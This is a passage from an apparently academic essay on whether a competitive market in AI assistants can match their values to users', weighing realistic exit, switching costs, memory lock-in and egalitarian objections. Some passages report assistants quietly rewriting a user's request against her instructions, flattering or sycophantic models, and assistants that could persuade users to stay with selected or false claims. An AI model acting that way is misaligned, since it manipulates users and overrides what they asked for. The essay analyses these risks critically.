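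Schaeffer and colleagues found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that changing the prompt alone made answers more diverse. Still, of the 750 answers about time that they collected from 15 models made by three companies, 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. They leave open whether the "hivemind" exists.

Metaphors are a poor guide to values, though, because two assistants could both call time a river and still give opposite advice to the physician who made the dosing error. More relevant evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues and Mitic and colleagues, who found that none of 23 models put autonomy or helpfulness first. The market alignment condition can still hold for a user who puts autonomy first, because the providers' weights can average out to hers. Suppose one provider gives safety a weight of 0.45, autonomy 0.40 and honesty 0.15, and another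 gives them 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. Neither puts autonomy first, but their average does, with weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The condition can't hold exactly if every provider gives autonomy less weight than she does, or if every provider gives it more, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged. The same applies to safety and honesty.

The market pluralist should worry most about pressures that push all providers the same way. Providers that sell subscriptions or advertising gain when people use their assistants more, and all providers fear lawsuits and bad publicity. They may also have to obey the same government. Providers under these pressures resemble the makers who both prefer a prescription to rest, and they could differ on many other questions without correcting the bias they share. Zhang and colleagues could have missed such a bias because they looked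 for disagreement.

Collina and colleagues offer a more hopeful reason to expect the condition to hold. If every provider sincerely tries to match the user's preferences and errs at random, the errors average out. With three drugs and ten possible patient conditions, their formula guarantees a 95 per cent chance that ε is at most 0.05 only when there are more than 1,400 independent providers. Fewer might be enough, since the formula doesn't give the minimum. But the market has only a handful of leading providers, and they train on much the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

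### What the theorems leave out

These models leave out payments. A provider cares what the user does, but it gets nothing extra when she chooses its assistant over a rival's. In practice, a company also wants her subscription, which gives it another reason to please her. But it may charge more than she can pay, and she may choose a worse assistant because it is cheaper. The theorems also ignore the difficulty of switching, which matters a great deal to someone with years of conversations stored with one company.

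These results require the user to know how each model behaves and to draw the right conclusions from its answers. A hospital that compares thousands of patients' results might come close to this. The man who wants to put his savings into a restaurant will open only one, so he learns which assistant gave better advice only after he has spent the money. The third result allows the user to make imprecise choices but still assumes that she interprets the evidence correctly. None of the results covers a user who trusts the most confident assistant.

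Her preferences also stay fixed. Persuasion in these models works only by changing what people believe about the facts, so the theorems don't cover a flattering assistant that changes her preferences.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a lot about the providers. Each provider commits to a model and can't change it after users have chosen, though companies often update their assistants. The providers also have to reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games. Equilibrium ensures only that no provider can gain by acting alone. For example, two campaigns that could make a binding agreement would agree to tell no one where to vote, even if their chatbots could personalise.

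Finally, the guarantee covers only users. In the model with many users, each user's payoff depends only on her own action and the facts, so no user can harm another. For a physician who wants to hide a dosing error, the ideal provider in these theorems is the one that best helps him hide it.

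## What a real right to leave requires

The theorems about competition describe a user who knows how every assistant behaves, moves between them freely and never changes her preferences. Ruth, who wanted to leave a community that had taught her almost no arithmetic, had none of these advantages. She had a formal right to leave, since nobody would have stopped her, but she lacked realistic exit, which is a right to leave that a person can use.

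The difference matters more to market pluralists than to Kukathas. For him, the right to leave protects the individual's conscience, and a community that nobody leaves may be legitimate. In a market, leaving is also supposed to discipline the providers. If dissatisfied users stay, a provider has little reason to change its assistant.

### Okin, Galston and the price of leaving

Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues that girls and women, who have more reason than their brothers to leave patriarchal religious and cultural groups, are often less able to. Okin is replying to liberals who would leave such groups alone, usually with the proviso that any member may go. Many of these groups give girls less schooling than boys, so girls have fewer ways to earn a living outside. Families may marry them off young, sometimes against their will. Girls also grow up hearing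 that a good woman obeys, so leaving can seem like a failing rather than a choice.

People who can't leave a group also have less power inside it. Okin had argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that the spouse who would lose less from a divorce has more power in the marriage, because the other can't credibly threaten to leave. A group's leaders likewise have little reason to make concessions to women who have nowhere else to live.

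"Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995), by the American political theorist William Galston, lists what people need to be able to leave a group. His list has some authority with defenders of toleration because he wants the state to protect ways of life that don't prize autonomy. Members need a chance to learn that other ways of life exist and the ability to assess them. They must be free from brainwashing and from serious pressure that falls short of physical force, and they must be fit to take part in at least one other way of life. Ruth doesn't meet the last condition, and her brother, who has never heard of a life he would prefer, doesn't meet the first. Okin thought that meeting these conditions for girls would take much more public intervention than Galston allowed.

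Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013). As in Ruth's case, he thinks people are still free to leave even if they would lose a lot by doing so. He is right about some losses. If every loss made people less free to leave, a community would make its members less free by treating them well, because they would have more to lose.

But that covers only the loss of what the group itself provides. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for changing their religion asked for a share of the property they had spent years building up. Canada's Supreme Court refused because colony members had agreed to own everything in common. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that a church that can send people away with nothing can effectively stop them from changing their faith. The men lost the product of their own work as well as the colony's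 company. Ruth's case is worse still, because her community left her without skills she would need anywhere.

These arguments suggest five conditions for realistic exit:

| Condition | How Ruth's community might break it | How an AI provider might break it |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the alternatives | It tells her nothing about other towns | It hides the instructions that shape its answers |
| One of them is worth going to | No other town will take her in | Every rival has the trait she wants to escape |
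| She can bear the cost | She would need years of schooling first | She would lose years of stored conversations |
| Nobody punishes her for going | Her family must shun her | It charges her a fee or destroys her work |
| The group hasn't manufactured her wish to stay | It raises her to think outsiders are wicked | Its assistant persuades her that rivals are dangerous |

### Whether there is anywhere better to go

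An adult with a phone can find several assistants in a few minutes. ChatGPT is by far the largest, with more than 900 million users, but it has not driven out the others. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* examined worldwide app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and it found little sign that the leading assistants were taking users from one another.

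That is good news about the supply of alternatives, but weak evidence that people use them to leave a provider. When millions of newcomers arrive, a provider can grow without winning over anyone else's customers, even if it disappoints some of its own. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) warns that coexistence may fade as growth slows and capital gets scarcer.

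Two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, fear that AI will tend towards monopoly whatever users want. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of production and the quantity Q is split into Q₁ and Q₂, then

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

AI seems to fit the definition of a natural monopoly, because training a leading model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, and a rival has to spend a similar amount before it has any customers. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry that a popular assistant will collect more conversations to train on, which will make it better and attract more users, until nobody can catch up.

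Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, reply that the absolute size of the training bill matters less than its size relative to the market. By their rough figures, a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in $10 billion in revenue. One firm would spend $6 billion. Two firms that split the customers would spend $7 billion, because each has to train a model. One firm is still cheaper, which meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly, but each of the two would take in $5 billion and spend $3.5 billion, so both could survive.

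The calculation leaves out research. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies are losing a lot of money, which they attribute mainly to spending on research and growth. But research is also a fixed cost, and a rival that wants to stay at the frontier must pay for its own.

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that a company that doesn't try to stay at the frontier can match today's best model about six months later for a fraction of the price. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3, a much stronger model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. They also cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, the $100 million OpenAI reported for GPT-4 would fall to about $12 million in two years, so DeepSeek was either unusually efficient or left some costs out. Critics say it left out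 the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

On data, they argue that companies now improve their models mostly by training them on hard problems with checkable answers, and that users' conversations are nearly irrelevant to this training. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one version became sycophantic. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for o3 and, a few months later, $1.25 for its stronger successor, GPT-5.

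This is persuasive about price and capability, but someone may have ten cheap, capable assistants to choose from and find none with the values she wants. The most useful part of the argument for market pluralism is that many of the fast followers release models that anyone can download. A church or a cooperative can adapt such a model, and the company that made it can't take it back.

A provider that rents a model from a large lab is in a weaker position. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that the labs are moving into applications and could degrade or deny service to the smaller firms they now compete with. If a lab did this to a small religious assistant that ran on its model, users could lose the assistant they prefer even if no one objected to its religion.

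Goldstein and Salib also set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they concede look more concentrated. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws mostly on those markets to make the opposite case. It argues that established technology companies control computing power, data, models and the channels to customers, and could use that control to stifle competition. *Contested Ground* (2025), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, also finds the supply side more concentrated than the products people use, though it finds little of the data feedback that entrenched search engines and social media.

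Forecasts differ on how concentrated the AI market will become. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. RAND, an American research institute, expects several AI ecosystems to survive, according to *The AI market is unlikely to settle into a simple winner-take-all outcome*. ChatGPT-5.5 wrote this summary of RAND's April 2026 working paper for the blogger Pascal's newsletter. RAND adapts the Bass model, a standard account of how new products spread, in which some people adopt independently and others imitate them. It adds switching between products and makes adoption depend on "relative net value", a product's worth to a user minus its cost, compared with the alternatives. Because users value different things, a costly frontier system, a cheap one and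 a specialised one can all grow at once. In this model, switching costs slow users down but don't stop them from leaving if the alternatives get sufficiently better. The summary deserves some caution because a chatbot wrote it, and a model that allows several ecosystems to coexist doesn't show that they will.

Having many sellers is also not enough for pluralism. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sketches four futures according to whether models become interchangeable and whether they stay expensive to build. In "Generic AI", models are cheap and interchangeable, like medicines whose patents have expired, so users have plenty of suppliers but no clearly different products to choose from. "Specialized Frontiers" gives them that choice because models are cheap to build but suited to different niches. Gahntz thinks the outcome is still open.

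### What a user leaves behind

The economist Jason Furman argues in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) that people had to join Facebook because others were on it, but one person can use Claude while another uses ChatGPT, and switching is "so far relatively easy". Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) add in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that consumers use several AI products side by side, whereas they tended to stick with the default browser.

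Having a second app doesn't show that someone could do without the first, though. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) distinguishes trying another assistant from regularly giving it some of one's tasks. It also examines whether people who rely on one assistant do so because it is better or because of habit and the effort of switching. The answer matters to pluralists, who would like to treat loyalty as a sign of approval. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes the same ambiguity in usage after new models come out. Trying a model may be harder than it seems, customers may have built their software around an old one, or different models may suit different people.

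Memory is the barrier to leaving most likely to grow. An assistant that stores conversations gradually learns about a user's work, family and health. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) suggests that switching then means teaching a new assistant all of this again, and that the loss is psychological as well as practical if the user has confided in the old one. The paper hypothesizes that such memories will make switching harder and help leading firms keep their customers, but it does not measure this effect. The prediction is weaker where people can take their history with them, which depends partly on the law.

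Suppose a woman has talked to one assistant for three years about her divorce and her diabetes. A rival now has values she prefers, but it has no information about her. Like Chloe, for whom a better share wasn't worth moving for, she may stay even though she would rather be with the rival. Kukathas could say that by leaving she gives up a benefit the provider gave her. That is true of the assistant's skill, but much of what she would lose is information she gave it, which makes her more like the men in *Hofer*.

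Leaving is also harder for some users than for others. New users lose almost nothing by leaving, while the people who have confided most, perhaps because they have nobody else to talk to, have the most to lose. Okin's pattern could therefore appear among AI users without anyone intending it, since someone isolated and unhappy may have the strongest reasons to question an assistant's influence and also find the assistant hardest to give up.

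### Assistants that come with something else

An assistant may also come with a phone, a browser or an office package. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) describes how established companies build AI into their existing products to keep users from leaving. This can make the products better and cheaper to use. Regulators worry about tying, which means requiring customers to take one product to get another, and about companies favouring their own services.

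Bundling an assistant with other products makes it harder to leave, even when nobody forbids it. A user who dislikes the assistant in their email program can open a different one in another window, but may have to copy messages across by hand. To get an equally convenient replacement, they might have to change their email program, their calendar and perhaps their phone. Bundling therefore raises switching costs. The OECD lists low switching costs, limited gatekeeping and an absence of exclusionary behaviour among the things users need if competition is to benefit them in the long run.

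Many employers themselves do not rely on a single AI model. In a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders reported by Harvard's D3 institute, nearly 90 per cent said their organisations used generative AI. Most of these organisations used several models at once, often some mix of ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini. The researchers suggest that one motive is to avoid lock-in.

Switching costs may not stay low. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the AI as Normal Technology site, acknowledges that they are low now and that the models are fairly interchangeable. But it predicts that the labs will also sell more of the surrounding software, which would be harder for a company to replace.

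A company's staff don't share its freedom to leave an AI provider. A clerk who refuses to use the assistant her employer has bought may lose her job, so the condition that people can leave without penalty isn't met for her, even though the provider hasn't punished her.

### Finding out what an assistant values

Even a person who can leave easily needs a reason to go, and it is hard to tell an assistant's values from ordinary use. Its instructions are usually hidden, and a company's next model may not behave like its last. Some values show only in rare cases. The physician who gave the wrong dose may have used his assistant happily for two years before he learned whether it would press him to tell the patient. By then he needed an answer and did not want to compare assistants.

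Reading the provider's terms might help, but few people know them. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* examines why people who say they care about privacy do little to protect it. It concludes that ignorance explains the gap better than indifference, because many users don't know whether a platform trains on their conversations. Finding out how an assistant weighs honesty against kindness would be harder still, because that is much more difficult to state than a yes-or-no company policy.

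This counts against the market as it is, but it is also a modest defence of it. If people are choosing out of ignorance rather than indifference, publishing test results in plain language might change what they choose.

Galston's requirement that people be able to assess the alternatives is harder to meet. A user may think an assistant that fluently gives wrong information is better than a careful one. She can check answers about her tax return against the official guidance, but she has no comparable source for checking advice about whether to forgive her sister.

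### When the assistant shapes the wish to stay

The first four conditions don't cover a user who knows the alternatives, can afford them and would lose nothing by leaving, but doesn't want to leave because her assistant has changed what she wants.

The remaining condition can't demand that people form their wishes without outside influence. Schools and churches change people's wishes on purpose, and a woman's love of opera isn't suspect just because a teacher instilled it. Kukathas protects convictions whatever their origin, and Galston objects only to brainwashing and comparable pressure. Most of what an assistant might do to a user's wishes is milder than that.

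One useful test of a change in someone's preferences is whether they would stand by it if they understood how it had happened. A man who comes to prefer blunt advice because he has seen flattering advice go wrong would probably stand by the change. The man with the restaurant plan might not, because his assistant has taught him to expect agreement. The test is imperfect, since an assistant that shapes his wishes can also shape what he thinks of the process. He needs an outside check, such as a friend or a second assistant that isn't controlled by the same company.

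The best evidence about how far AI can change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a persuader, either a leading AI model or a human, and rated it again. The humans included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants weren't told which kind of persuader they had.

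The AI models beat every group. They outscored the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Of the debaters, 43 had another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve significantly. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write at a human's pace and length.

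Speed mattered because it let the AI make more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether the participant felt lied to.

That finding makes it harder to describe the change as learning. Some participants surely learned something, and Hackenburg and colleagues allow that AI persuasion could leave people better informed. But if false claims work about as well as true ones, a person who changes her mind has little way of knowing which kind persuaded her, so the test of whether she would stand by the change becomes hard to apply.

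In September 2026, the researchers surveyed the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, the AI had persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers who had worked for the charity's fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

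None of this measures whether users want to stay with a provider. Participants gave their opinions on policies and decided what to do with a pound, but they did not choose an assistant, pay for one or have the chance to leave one. A short conversation can shift someone's opinion about taxation without making them fond of the chatbot. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, which companies don't normally do with a general assistant, and the participants were paid strangers rather than people who had confided in it for years.

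The study does establish a capacity that a provider could use to keep users from leaving. Users sometimes ask their assistant whether a rival would suit them better, and the provider has an interest in the answer. An assistant that answered with thirty selected facts in its own favour might persuade some of them to stay. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could tilt a political debate by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for, even if everyone had equal access to the best models.

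The effects fade, which could reassure a pluralist because it suggests that someone who leaves would get most of her old opinions back. But someone who stays may talk to her assistant every day, and new conversations could renew the effects before they fade. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. An experimenter could study why people want to stay by randomly assigning them to assistants with different values for six months, then letting them switch for free and take their history along. If most people preferred the assistant they were assigned, loyalty would be poor evidence of a good match, though the experimenter would still have to separate persuasion from familiarity.

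An assistant can also interfere by holding a user to wishes she has given up. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that treat what they remember about a person as grounds for contesting or redirecting her present instruction. Suppose a woman has complained about her brother for months and now asks for a warm birthday message to him. One assistant might quietly write a cool message, while another might argue with her. In the paper's tests, assistants that substituted their own version completed the task but departed from the user's request. When assistants resisted openly, users finished fewer tasks, but the messages they sent were faithful to their instructions. Quiet substitution is worse for realistic exit because the user may never notice that her request was changed.

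Pluralists can fairly point out that an official assistant would also shape people's wishes, and that its users would have no rival to compare it with. A user who consults two companies' assistants has some protection against either one's attempts to win her loyalty, since each company has a motive to expose the other. But the companies have no motive to correct a bias their assistants share, so she could switch every month and find each new assistant encouraging her to rely on AI.

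## The egalitarian objection from unequal purchasing and bargaining power

A user may know the alternatives, be able to switch and be free of her assistant's influence, and still find that nobody sells an assistant with the values she wants. Often the reason is money. Egalitarians object that providers respond to the people who can pay them, so a market in AI values offers more choice to the rich than to the poor. They add that even paying customers must accept the provider's terms.

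### Who gets a provider

Suppose an assistant with distinctive values costs $6 million a year to run. Fifty thousand people want one kind of assistant and will each pay $20 a month for it, so serving them brings in $12 million a year. Another fifty thousand want a different assistant just as much but can afford only $5 a month. Serving them would bring in $3 million a year, so no provider offers the assistant they want.

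If an assistant costs $500,000 a month, it needs 25,000 subscribers paying $20 or 100,000 paying $5. One richer customer therefore has as much influence over which assistants exist as four poorer ones. If a group of 50,000 richer customers split in half over a point of doctrine, each half could still have its own assistant, while a poorer group of the same size could not support even one.

The amount people pay is also a bad measure of how much they care, because $5 can be harder for one person to find than $20 is for another. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend markets as part of the best way to govern the far future, but they acknowledge that economists measure market efficiency in prices and that a dollar is worth less to someone who has plenty. An essay published by the American Social Science Research Council describes greater wealth as one way to make sure your interests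 count. A company deciding which assistant to build has little reason to consider the poorer group's interests.

A pluralist can reply that a majority vote might give both groups nothing, since fifty thousand people are a tiny minority in most countries. That is true, so the market serves the richer group better than a vote would. But the poorer group would use an assistant designed for other people under either system. Many of the people Mitic and colleagues surveyed seemed not to mind much which values an assistant puts first, and for people like them this loss is small. It is larger for people whose convictions the general assistants offend.

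### Terms that nobody negotiates

The richer group has its assistant, but its members can't bargain over the assistant's values. The provider sets the terms, and each subscriber accepts them or goes without. A subscriber's $240 a year is 0.002 per cent of the provider's revenue, so threatening to leave gives her none of the bargaining power that members have in Nozick's model.

The subscribers would have a lot of power if they acted together. If 30,000 of them left, revenue would fall to $4.8 million and the provider would lose money. But they would first have to find one another and agree on what to ask for. The Pentagon doesn't have this difficulty, because it is a single buyer with a large budget.

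Standard terms are not unfair in themselves. Competition can protect people who never bargain if enough of them notice a bad term and leave. Shoppers don't negotiate with a supermarket over its bread recipe, for example, but the bread is usually fine because those who dislike it buy another loaf. Competition gives much less protection against a bad value in an AI system, because that value may show only in rare cases.

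According to *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014), Nozick suggests that limited options make an agreement involuntary only if the people who limited them had no right to do so. By this test, a subscriber who signs up for the only assistant she can afford has chosen freely and has nothing to complain about, as long as nobody violated her rights. Egalitarians think the test ignores too much of what makes an agreement fair.

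### Fair deals with an unfair result

John Rawls gives the best-known reason for looking beyond single agreements. In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, Rawls (1978) holds that justice concerns first of all how a society's main institutions fit together, including its constitution, forms of property, economy and the family. Even if everyone starts with a fair share and makes fair agreements, wealth may collect in a few hands over several generations. People will then have to make agreements with parties far richer than themselves, and those agreements will no longer be free and fair, even though nobody has cheated.

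Rawls concludes that a society needs background justice, meaning rules that keep restoring fair conditions, such as taxes on inheritance and equal opportunity in education. He compares these rules to the draft in professional basketball, in which the weakest teams get the first choice of new players. The draft keeps the teams evenly enough matched for a decent game without taking points away from the champions.

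AI companies could produce the same drift without anyone being dishonest or breaking a promise or a law. A few of them please their customers, spend the revenue on chips and researchers, and improve faster than anyone else. Ten years later, a cooperative that wants to train its own model can't afford to.

Rawls also objects that Nozick treats the state like any other private association, so that people live under "a network of private agreements" and have no public law that applies equally to everyone (quoted and discussed in Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *The Later Rawls's Critique of Libertarianism*, 2012). Freeman's *Illiberal Libertarians* (2001) compares this to feudalism, which also based political power on private contracts. In a market for AI values, what a user may demand of her assistant would similarly depend on the contract she could get.

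The blogger at Bleeding Heart Libertarians thinks Rawls was basically right about Nozick. He replies to Rawls that a common system of law could grow up without a state, from courts that people choose to use. Yet he supposes that protection agencies in such a society would raise their prices slightly to fund a basic income if some people fell below a decent minimum. He thereby concedes Rawls's point that people need adequate means as well as the right to make contracts, though he doesn't claim that this arrangement is politically feasible.

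The force of Rawls's argument depends on what is supposed to be wrong with the later agreements. *The Limits of Background Justice* distinguishes two readings. On the first, the inequalities destroy a kind of free agreement that libertarians themselves value, so libertarians ought to worry about them. On the second, libertarian principles never guaranteed real freedom or fairness. The article attributes the second reading to Rawls, and a libertarian can resist it by rejecting its ideal of fairness.

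The article's main conclusion is that Rawls's argument can't determine who falls under the same background rules. This matters for AI because the same companies sell in many countries. If the richer fifty thousand live in Canada and the poorer fifty thousand in Kenya, the argument does not establish that Canadians owe Kenyans anything, and that claim needs a separate defense.

### What a customer agrees to

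Nozick's most famous argument against rules like Rawls's is about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from any distribution of money that you consider fair. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket, a million fans gladly pay, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick sees no injustice in the result. He concludes that people who are free to spend as they like will upset any fixed pattern of distribution.

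The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, a chapter of *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), that a fan who pays to see Chamberlain play has not agreed to live in a society where he is far richer than everybody else. If she had considered that result, she might have preferred to keep the old distribution and miss the game. One of Cohen's reasons for limiting wealth, quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005), is to stop a person "acquiring, through his holdings, an unacceptable amount of power over others".

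Cohen's point applies better to AI providers than to basketball players. A woman who pays $20 a month for help with her accounts has not agreed that the company should also shape how millions of other people's assistants talk about religion, but her payment helps it do so. She could cancel in protest, but she would lose the help and barely affect the company. She can therefore keep paying and vote to limit the company's power without contradicting herself. Cohen's reply doesn't establish what the limit should be, though, and a low one could prevent a promising rival from growing large enough to compete.

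Cohen also argues that property rights restrict freedom as well as protect it. In *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, a draft opposing Cohen, Freiman illustrates this claim with someone who walks into Yankee Stadium without a ticket. The guards who force him out may be justified, but they still restrict his freedom. Someone who can't afford a paid AI assistant is in the same position as the man without a ticket.

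### Relations between equals

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks many egalitarians pay too much attention to who has how much. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she criticises theories that try to compensate people for bad luck, which in some versions includes having expensive tastes. She argues that equality is a relationship in which each person accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. Its opposite is a hierarchy in which some people command, exclude or despise others.

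Anderson regards domination as a loss of freedom even when someone has agreed to it in a contract. She also thinks people are not free if others can shut them out of social life or if they depend abjectly on others. On her view, then, a provider must be able to justify its terms to a user even after the user has clicked "accept".

Anderson's theory gives less support to the complaint about the missing assistant. She would guarantee everyone lifelong access to what they need to escape oppression, earn a living and take part in society as equal citizens. This includes medical care, education, telecommunications and knowledge of one's own options. It does not include free card lessons or holidays in Tahiti, because lacking them doesn't make anyone oppressed.

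If employers and public offices come to expect people to use AI, a competent assistant will belong in the same category as telecommunications, but an assistant that exactly matches one's own moral temperament seems more like the card lessons. So on Anderson's view, the poorer group probably has no claim to a $6 million assistant of its own.

Suppose, though, that every assistant the members of a small church can afford treats their beliefs as a symptom of some underlying problem. Anderson counts cultural imperialism as a form of oppression, so they would have a claim against this treatment. But the obvious remedy is to make the cheap assistants more respectful, which would require a rule for all providers. Paying for one more provider would leave the others free to keep insulting them.

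### Free tiers and falling costs

Pluralists can point out that poorer people already get capable AI for free. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* lists US monthly prices of $8 for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. In January 2026, iDrop News' *OpenAI Breaks the $20 Barrier with New ChatGPT Go Tier* compared the cheaper plans with the free one. The software developer Simon Willison noted differences in their context windows, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

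| | Free | Go | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $0 | $8 | $20 |
| Advertisements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Messages, roughly | 10 every 5 hours | 70 every 3 hours | 160 every 3 hours |
| Context window | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |

Sixteen thousand tokens is about 12,000 English words, enough for a tenancy agreement but not for years of letters about it. By August, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?*, free users also had some access to OpenAI's research and coding tools. Plus subscribers had higher limits and more advanced reasoning, and could create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up with a user's own instructions.

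This provides much of the adequate access that Anderson's theory requires. It helps much less if someone wants an assistant with different values, because a free user gets the same company's general assistant. She can tell it what she would like in conversation, but the feature closest to designing her own assistant costs $20 a month.

Advertisers help pay for the free plan. OpenAI has promised that advertisements won't influence ChatGPT's answers, though Willison says such influence has always been his biggest concern. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, advertisers usually pay more to reach people with money to spend. The poorer group's assistant would need another $5 per user per month from advertising to cover its costs, the same amount its users already pay.

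Falling costs help more. If the assistant cost $3 million a year to run, the poorer group's payments would just cover it. Training is getting cheaper quickly, but a small provider also has to pay for staff, testing and legal advice, and those costs may not fall. Some groups would remain below any new threshold. Fifty thousand people who could each pay $2 a month, for example, would bring in only $1.2 million a year. Even if the assistant were cheaper, its provider would still set the terms.

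### Groups that adapt a model themselves

The poorer group might not need a company, because many capable models are free to download and its members could adapt one with the help of volunteers. If they kept the cost below $3 million a year, their own payments would cover it. They could also decide together what the assistant should value, which makes this the only reply that addresses both the complaint about money and the one about bargaining.

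Pooling money for a shared assistant works best for people who are already organised. A church has a list of members, a treasurer and somewhere to meet. Fifty thousand night-shift cleaners may want an assistant that takes their side against employers, but they have none of these things and little time for committees. A wealthy donor could pay for the work, but then money would again buy a large say in the assistant's values.

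### Money instead of rules

Another reply is that the real problem is poverty, which the state should address directly. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana (2022), in *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, describe this as the dominant view among scholars who apply economics to law, who hold that taxes and transfers can achieve any desired level of equality more efficiently than changes to contract law can. Goldstein and Salib also propose to correct markets by moving money from rich to poor.

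In the example, the poorer group's assistant would break even if each member received another $5 a month and spent it on the assistant. They might spend the money on rent instead, unless it came as a voucher for AI. But a pluralist can say that the members know better than the government which they need more. This answers the complaint that the market ignores poor people, to the extent that it ignores them because they are poor. If incomes were equal and some group was still too small to support a provider, unequal wealth would not be the cause.

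But extra money doesn't give a subscriber more say over the terms. Anderson adds that a remedy should match the injustice, and that private satisfactions can't make up for public oppression. A monthly payment would not make it acceptable for an assistant to treat members of the small church with contempt. It also wouldn't help the tenant whom a landlord's AI system rejects, since she can't choose the system no matter how much money she has.

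Rawls also wants more than transfers. His background rules are meant to prevent excessive concentrations of private power, so they have to limit accumulation at the top as well as raise incomes at the bottom. Legal scholars once tended to think his theory didn't cover contracts, but Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana describe a newer view that it does. If that view is right, a legislature could require providers to give notice before they change an assistant's values, instead of leaving the whole problem to the tax system.

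### Whether unequal starts are unjust

Nozick would reject the objection's premise. He thinks people separately give things to one another, usually because they want something in return, rather than competing in a race for a single prize in which everyone deserves a fair start. He also denies that anyone has a right to equal opportunity, because providing it would use things that belong to other people. "No one has to supply you with a telephone" so that you can make an agreement, he writes, and he could say the same about an AI assistant.

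Nozick is more troubled by cases in which one person's advantages limit another's opportunities. If a better-qualified applicant had not existed, the employer might have hired you. Nozick compares this to a suitor who loses a woman to a cleverer and better-looking man. The winner didn't earn his looks or intelligence, but Nozick thinks the loser has no legitimate complaint, and certainly no claim to cosmetic surgery at other people's expense.

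In the $6 million example, the richer group doesn't prevent the poorer group from getting a provider, since the poorer group would have none even if the richer one had never existed. That changes if both groups need the same engineers or chips and the richer one bids up the price. Nozick would answer that outbidding people is not stealing from them, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks the richer users have done something wrong by paying for what they want.

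Egalitarians can make their case without accusing the richer users, though. *An egalitarian law of peoples* (1994), by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, argues that Nozick presents laissez-faire as the natural starting point and redistribution as a later interference, when both are possible sets of institutions with equal standing. The law already decides who owns a model, who may copy it and which writing a company may train it on. Different rules would give different people the means to start a provider, so Nozick has to argue for his rules as well.

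Nozick's theory protects wealth only if people acquired it legitimately, and much existing wealth was not acquired that way. *The Limits of Background Justice* notes that Nozick himself suggested Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities should benefit the worst off, as a rule of thumb for repairing past injustices.

Market pluralists could avoid the dispute over property by relying only on Nozick's argument about utopia, which doesn't assume his theory of rights. But that argument's definition of stability is biased against people with little money, because it considers only alternatives that could survive. The assistant that the poorer group wants can't survive on $5 a month, so their wish for it doesn't count against their current provider, though it would if they were richer.

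## The republican objection that users depend on a provider's goodwill

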